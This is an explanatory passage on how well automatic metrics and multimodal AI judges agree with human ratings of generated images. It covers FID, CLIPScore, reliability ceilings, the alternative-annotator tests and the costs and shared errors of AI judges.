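A metric can also follow people's scores for single images closely and still rank two generators in the wrong order when people rate them almost equally. This can happen if the metric slightly favours one generator's glossy style, because averaging over more images doesn't reduce that bias.

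### FID and CLIPScore

For a long time, the usual metric for realism was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an image-recognition network to measure how much a collection of generated pictures differs from a collection of real ones, and lower scores are better. FID cannot score a single picture, so researchers can only check whether it ranks generators in the same order as human raters do. CLIPScore, a common metric for prompt alignment, scores single images using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with texts.

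Otani and colleagues calculated both for the images in their main study:

| Source | Human fidelity | FID | Human alignment | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |

FID ranked CogView2 first, but human raters ranked it third. The rank correlation between FID and human ratings of fidelity is zero, though four generators are too few to estimate a correlation well. Judging by the images, the mismatch may arise because CogView2 produced irregular textures that FID did not detect.

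CLIPScore did better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the four generators, but this falls to 0.56 if we include the photographs. It scored LAFITE and Stable Diffusion above real photographs with their own captions. LAFITE's training objective included CLIP, which probably inflated its score. Any metric that developers train against can have the same problem.

### AI models that follow the raters' instructions

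Newer automatic judges are mostly multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images. Eldesokey and colleagues gave three of them, Molmo2-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and ChatGPT-5, much the same templates as they gave their human raters. The models couldn't paint the faulty regions of an image, so separate software did.

The models' scores had a moderate to strong rank correlation with human ratings on most of the factual skills, but the models had limitations in counting, scenes with several objects and rendered text. The correlation was poor for camera properties, such as whether a picture is a close-up, and substantially lower for aesthetic quality than for the factual skills. Qwen-3.5 did about as well as ChatGPT-5, although it is far smaller.

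The fault-finding software also agreed poorly with people. Eldesokey and colleagues suggest that it needs adapting to newer generators because it was trained on images from older ones. The human scores may be part of the problem, since raters marked less than 1% of the average image as faulty, which left little variation for the software to predict.

### The ceiling that noisy ratings set

A low correlation isn't always the judge's fault, because the human scores contain errors too. Suppose the average rating of an image, X, is the sum of a true score T and a random error. T is the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. A perfect judge would output T, and its correlation with X would be

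cov(T, X) ÷ (SD of T × SD of X) = SD of T ÷ SD of X = √reliability

The first step works because the error is unrelated to T, so the covariance of T and X is the variance of T. The second step works because reliability is the share of the variance of X that comes from T.

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of three raters a reliability of 0.67. Even a perfect judge should therefore correlate with that mean at no more than about 0.82. The table also shows how well a fourth person's ratings would correlate with the mean of the three:

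| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the mean of three | Ceiling for a perfect judge | Expected for a fourth rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

A judge that reaches a correlation of 0.6 when the ceiling is 0.82 has an estimated correlation of 0.6 ÷ 0.82 = 0.73 with the true scores, and it predicts the panel better than another person would. The ceiling is an expected value, so a judge can exceed it by luck in a small sample. A judge can also exceed the ceiling if its developers trained it on the same raters' scores.

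Noise in the ratings probably doesn't explain the poor results for aesthetic quality. Eldesokey and colleagues had six raters. Even if the raters agreed on aesthetic quality no better than they did on the 1-to-5 scale for artifacts, where alpha was 0.39, their mean rating would have a reliability of 0.79, and an automatic judge could reach a correlation of up to 0.89 with it.

The ceiling also helps in interpreting very high correlations, such as those in *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *FVH-Bench* tests whether image generators will make pictures that could help someone deceive or harm others, such as fabricated records. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt, how fully it showed the harmful content and how usable it was for the harmful purpose. Three people scored 300 of the pictures on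 the same criteria. The judges' average and the people's average had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the criterion, and typically differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points.

A correlation of 0.89 would be surprising unless the mean of three raters had a reliability of at least 0.89² = 0.79, which requires a single-rater reliability of at least 0.56. For a correlation of 0.94, the single-rater reliability would have to be at least 0.72. These are high figures for image ratings, but the raters had a detailed description of every score and practised on ten pictures first.

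The choice of pictures also raised the correlations. Zhu and colleagues deliberately sampled images from across the range of scores, and they warn that the correlations may not describe the benchmark's natural mix. A wide range of quality raises a correlation for the same reason that it raises alpha. If the judges' average and the human average each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, they will correlate at 0.94 when the standard deviation of the true scores is 1.2, but at only 0.74 when it is 0.5. Scores in the natural mix can fall in a narrow range. For example, about 95% of GPT Image 2's pictures scored above 4 for showing the harmful content.

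### Matching the order of nine generators

The human study in *TextCanvasBench* tested only how the generators ranked. Six graduate students rated 900 images containing text, which nine generators made from 100 prompts, half of them in English and half in Chinese. Each image got three ratings on each of four criteria (letter shape, text correctness, layout and style, and meaning), for a total of 2,700 rating records. Agreement between raters, measured by ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.62 for layout and style in English to 0.78 for letter shape in English.

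The automatic score combines text-recognition software with an AI model that works through a checklist for each image. Its ranking of the nine generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.983 with the human ranking in both languages (95% interval 0.950 to 0.983). With nine generators, a correlation of 0.983 means the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent generators, and 0.950 is equivalent to three such swaps.

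This is good evidence that the score can order generators that differ a lot. The automatic scores for English prompts ranged from 0.25 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 0.91 for GPT-Image-2, so a cruder judge might also have got most of the order right. The human and automatic averages also came from different sets of images, since people rated images for 50 prompts per language and the automatic ranking used the whole benchmark, so the result can't show whether the score is right about a particular image. The interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of raters or generators.

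The rankings from three other benchmarks correlated with the human ranking at only 0.54 to 0.73. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those benchmarks, because the human raters scored images made from *TextCanvasBench* prompts, chosen partly for their long texts, while the other benchmarks' published scores came from their own prompts. A generator that renders a short sign well may fail on a page of text, so two rankings could disagree and both be right.

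*TextCanvasBench* also tested the judge without human raters, by planting errors in 24 reference images. Changing the colour of a title lowered the colour score by 94.8 points out of 100. Swapping blocks of text, so that the right words were attached to the wrong objects, lowered the association score by 100 points but the score for correct text by only 0.2. Harmless changes to the spacing left the association score unchanged. This kind of test shows whether a judge detects a particular fault, which a correlation with human ratings cannot show, although planted faults may be easier to detect than those that generators make.

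### When an AI judge may replace a rater

No fixed correlation can settle whether an AI is good enough, because the ceiling varies from task to task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the AI matches a group of raters at least as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items:

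1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how far the AI's score and the left-out rater's score are from the remaining raters' scores.
3. Find the share of items on which the AI was at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater was at least as close as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, which allows for the AI being cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
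5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for making several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that over 100 images the AI is closer on 40, a crowd worker is closer on 30, and they tie on 30. Ties count for both, so the shares are 70% and 60%. The AI's share has to be significantly above 60% − 10% = 50%, and it is, with a p-value of about 0.01 before the correction.

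On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six AI models passed with at least one prompting method. None of the datasets contained ratings of generated images, but one contained ratings of skin lesion photographs. On that dataset, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) found similar variation across 20 language datasets, with the models' performance depending on the property they judged and on the human judges' expertise.

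The test needs the same people to rate a common set of items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings at random for each item, replaces one with the AI's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the original disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. For example, if the human alpha is 0.4, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.34.

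Across 18 AI models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. In one dataset of human judgments of how well captions matched photographs, human alpha was 0.87. The mixed panels reached only 0.64 to 0.85, and no AI passed. In a dataset of people's preferences between generated images, human alpha was only 0.12. The allowed loss for that dataset is 0.088, so alpha could fall to 0.03 and stay within the limit. In simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

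Low alpha on preferences may come from comparing images of similar quality rather than from careless raters. Either way, passing the test would be weak evidence that the AI can judge generated images.

### Cost, taste and shared errors

AI judges are much cheaper at scale. *TextCanvasBench* used one to score about 28,800 images (1,600 prompts, each in two languages, for nine generators). Three human ratings per image would have meant 86,400 rating records, 32 times as many as its human study produced.

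An AI judge also doesn't tire, and researchers can run the same version again next year, whereas a new panel of people may use the scale differently. Owners of commercial models can change or withdraw them, so a downloadable model such as Qwen-3.5 is safer for repeating a study. Even the same model doesn't always give the same answer twice. *TextCanvasBench* has its checklist judge assess every item twice, and a third time if the first two results conflict.

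The best reason to keep human raters is that people's tastes differ. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for scores on a scale, the ideal judge under their test always gives the average of the raters' scores. Like a mean opinion score, that average would hide a split between two groups with opposite tastes. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that followed the larger of two groups usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test separately for each group when researchers know each rater's group.

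Several AI judges are also less independent than several people. In *FVH-Bench*, the three judges' scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.93 with one another, but Zhu and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't show the scores are correct. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and 70% of that variance is common to all three, averaging their scores reduces the error variance only to 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.8, compared with 0.33 for three people whose errors are unrelated. Averaging a thousand such judges would still leave an error variance of about 0.7. People share errors too, such as mistaking sharpness for realism, and neither replacement test can detect a mistake that the raters and the AI share.

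Human ratings are a fair check on an AI judge only if they don't depend on AI. Crowd workers who ask a chatbot for a score will make AI judges look more accurate. A milder form of the problem can arise when raters work from an AI's suggestions. Lyu and colleagues had people review evidence of cultural values that AI models had proposed, though the reviewers could add their own. The automatic method that reached a kappa of 0.65 was compared with human labels based on its own proposals. It agreed less with labels based on the other method's proposals for the same 60 images. Teams can avoid this by collecting human scores before raters see any of the judge's output.
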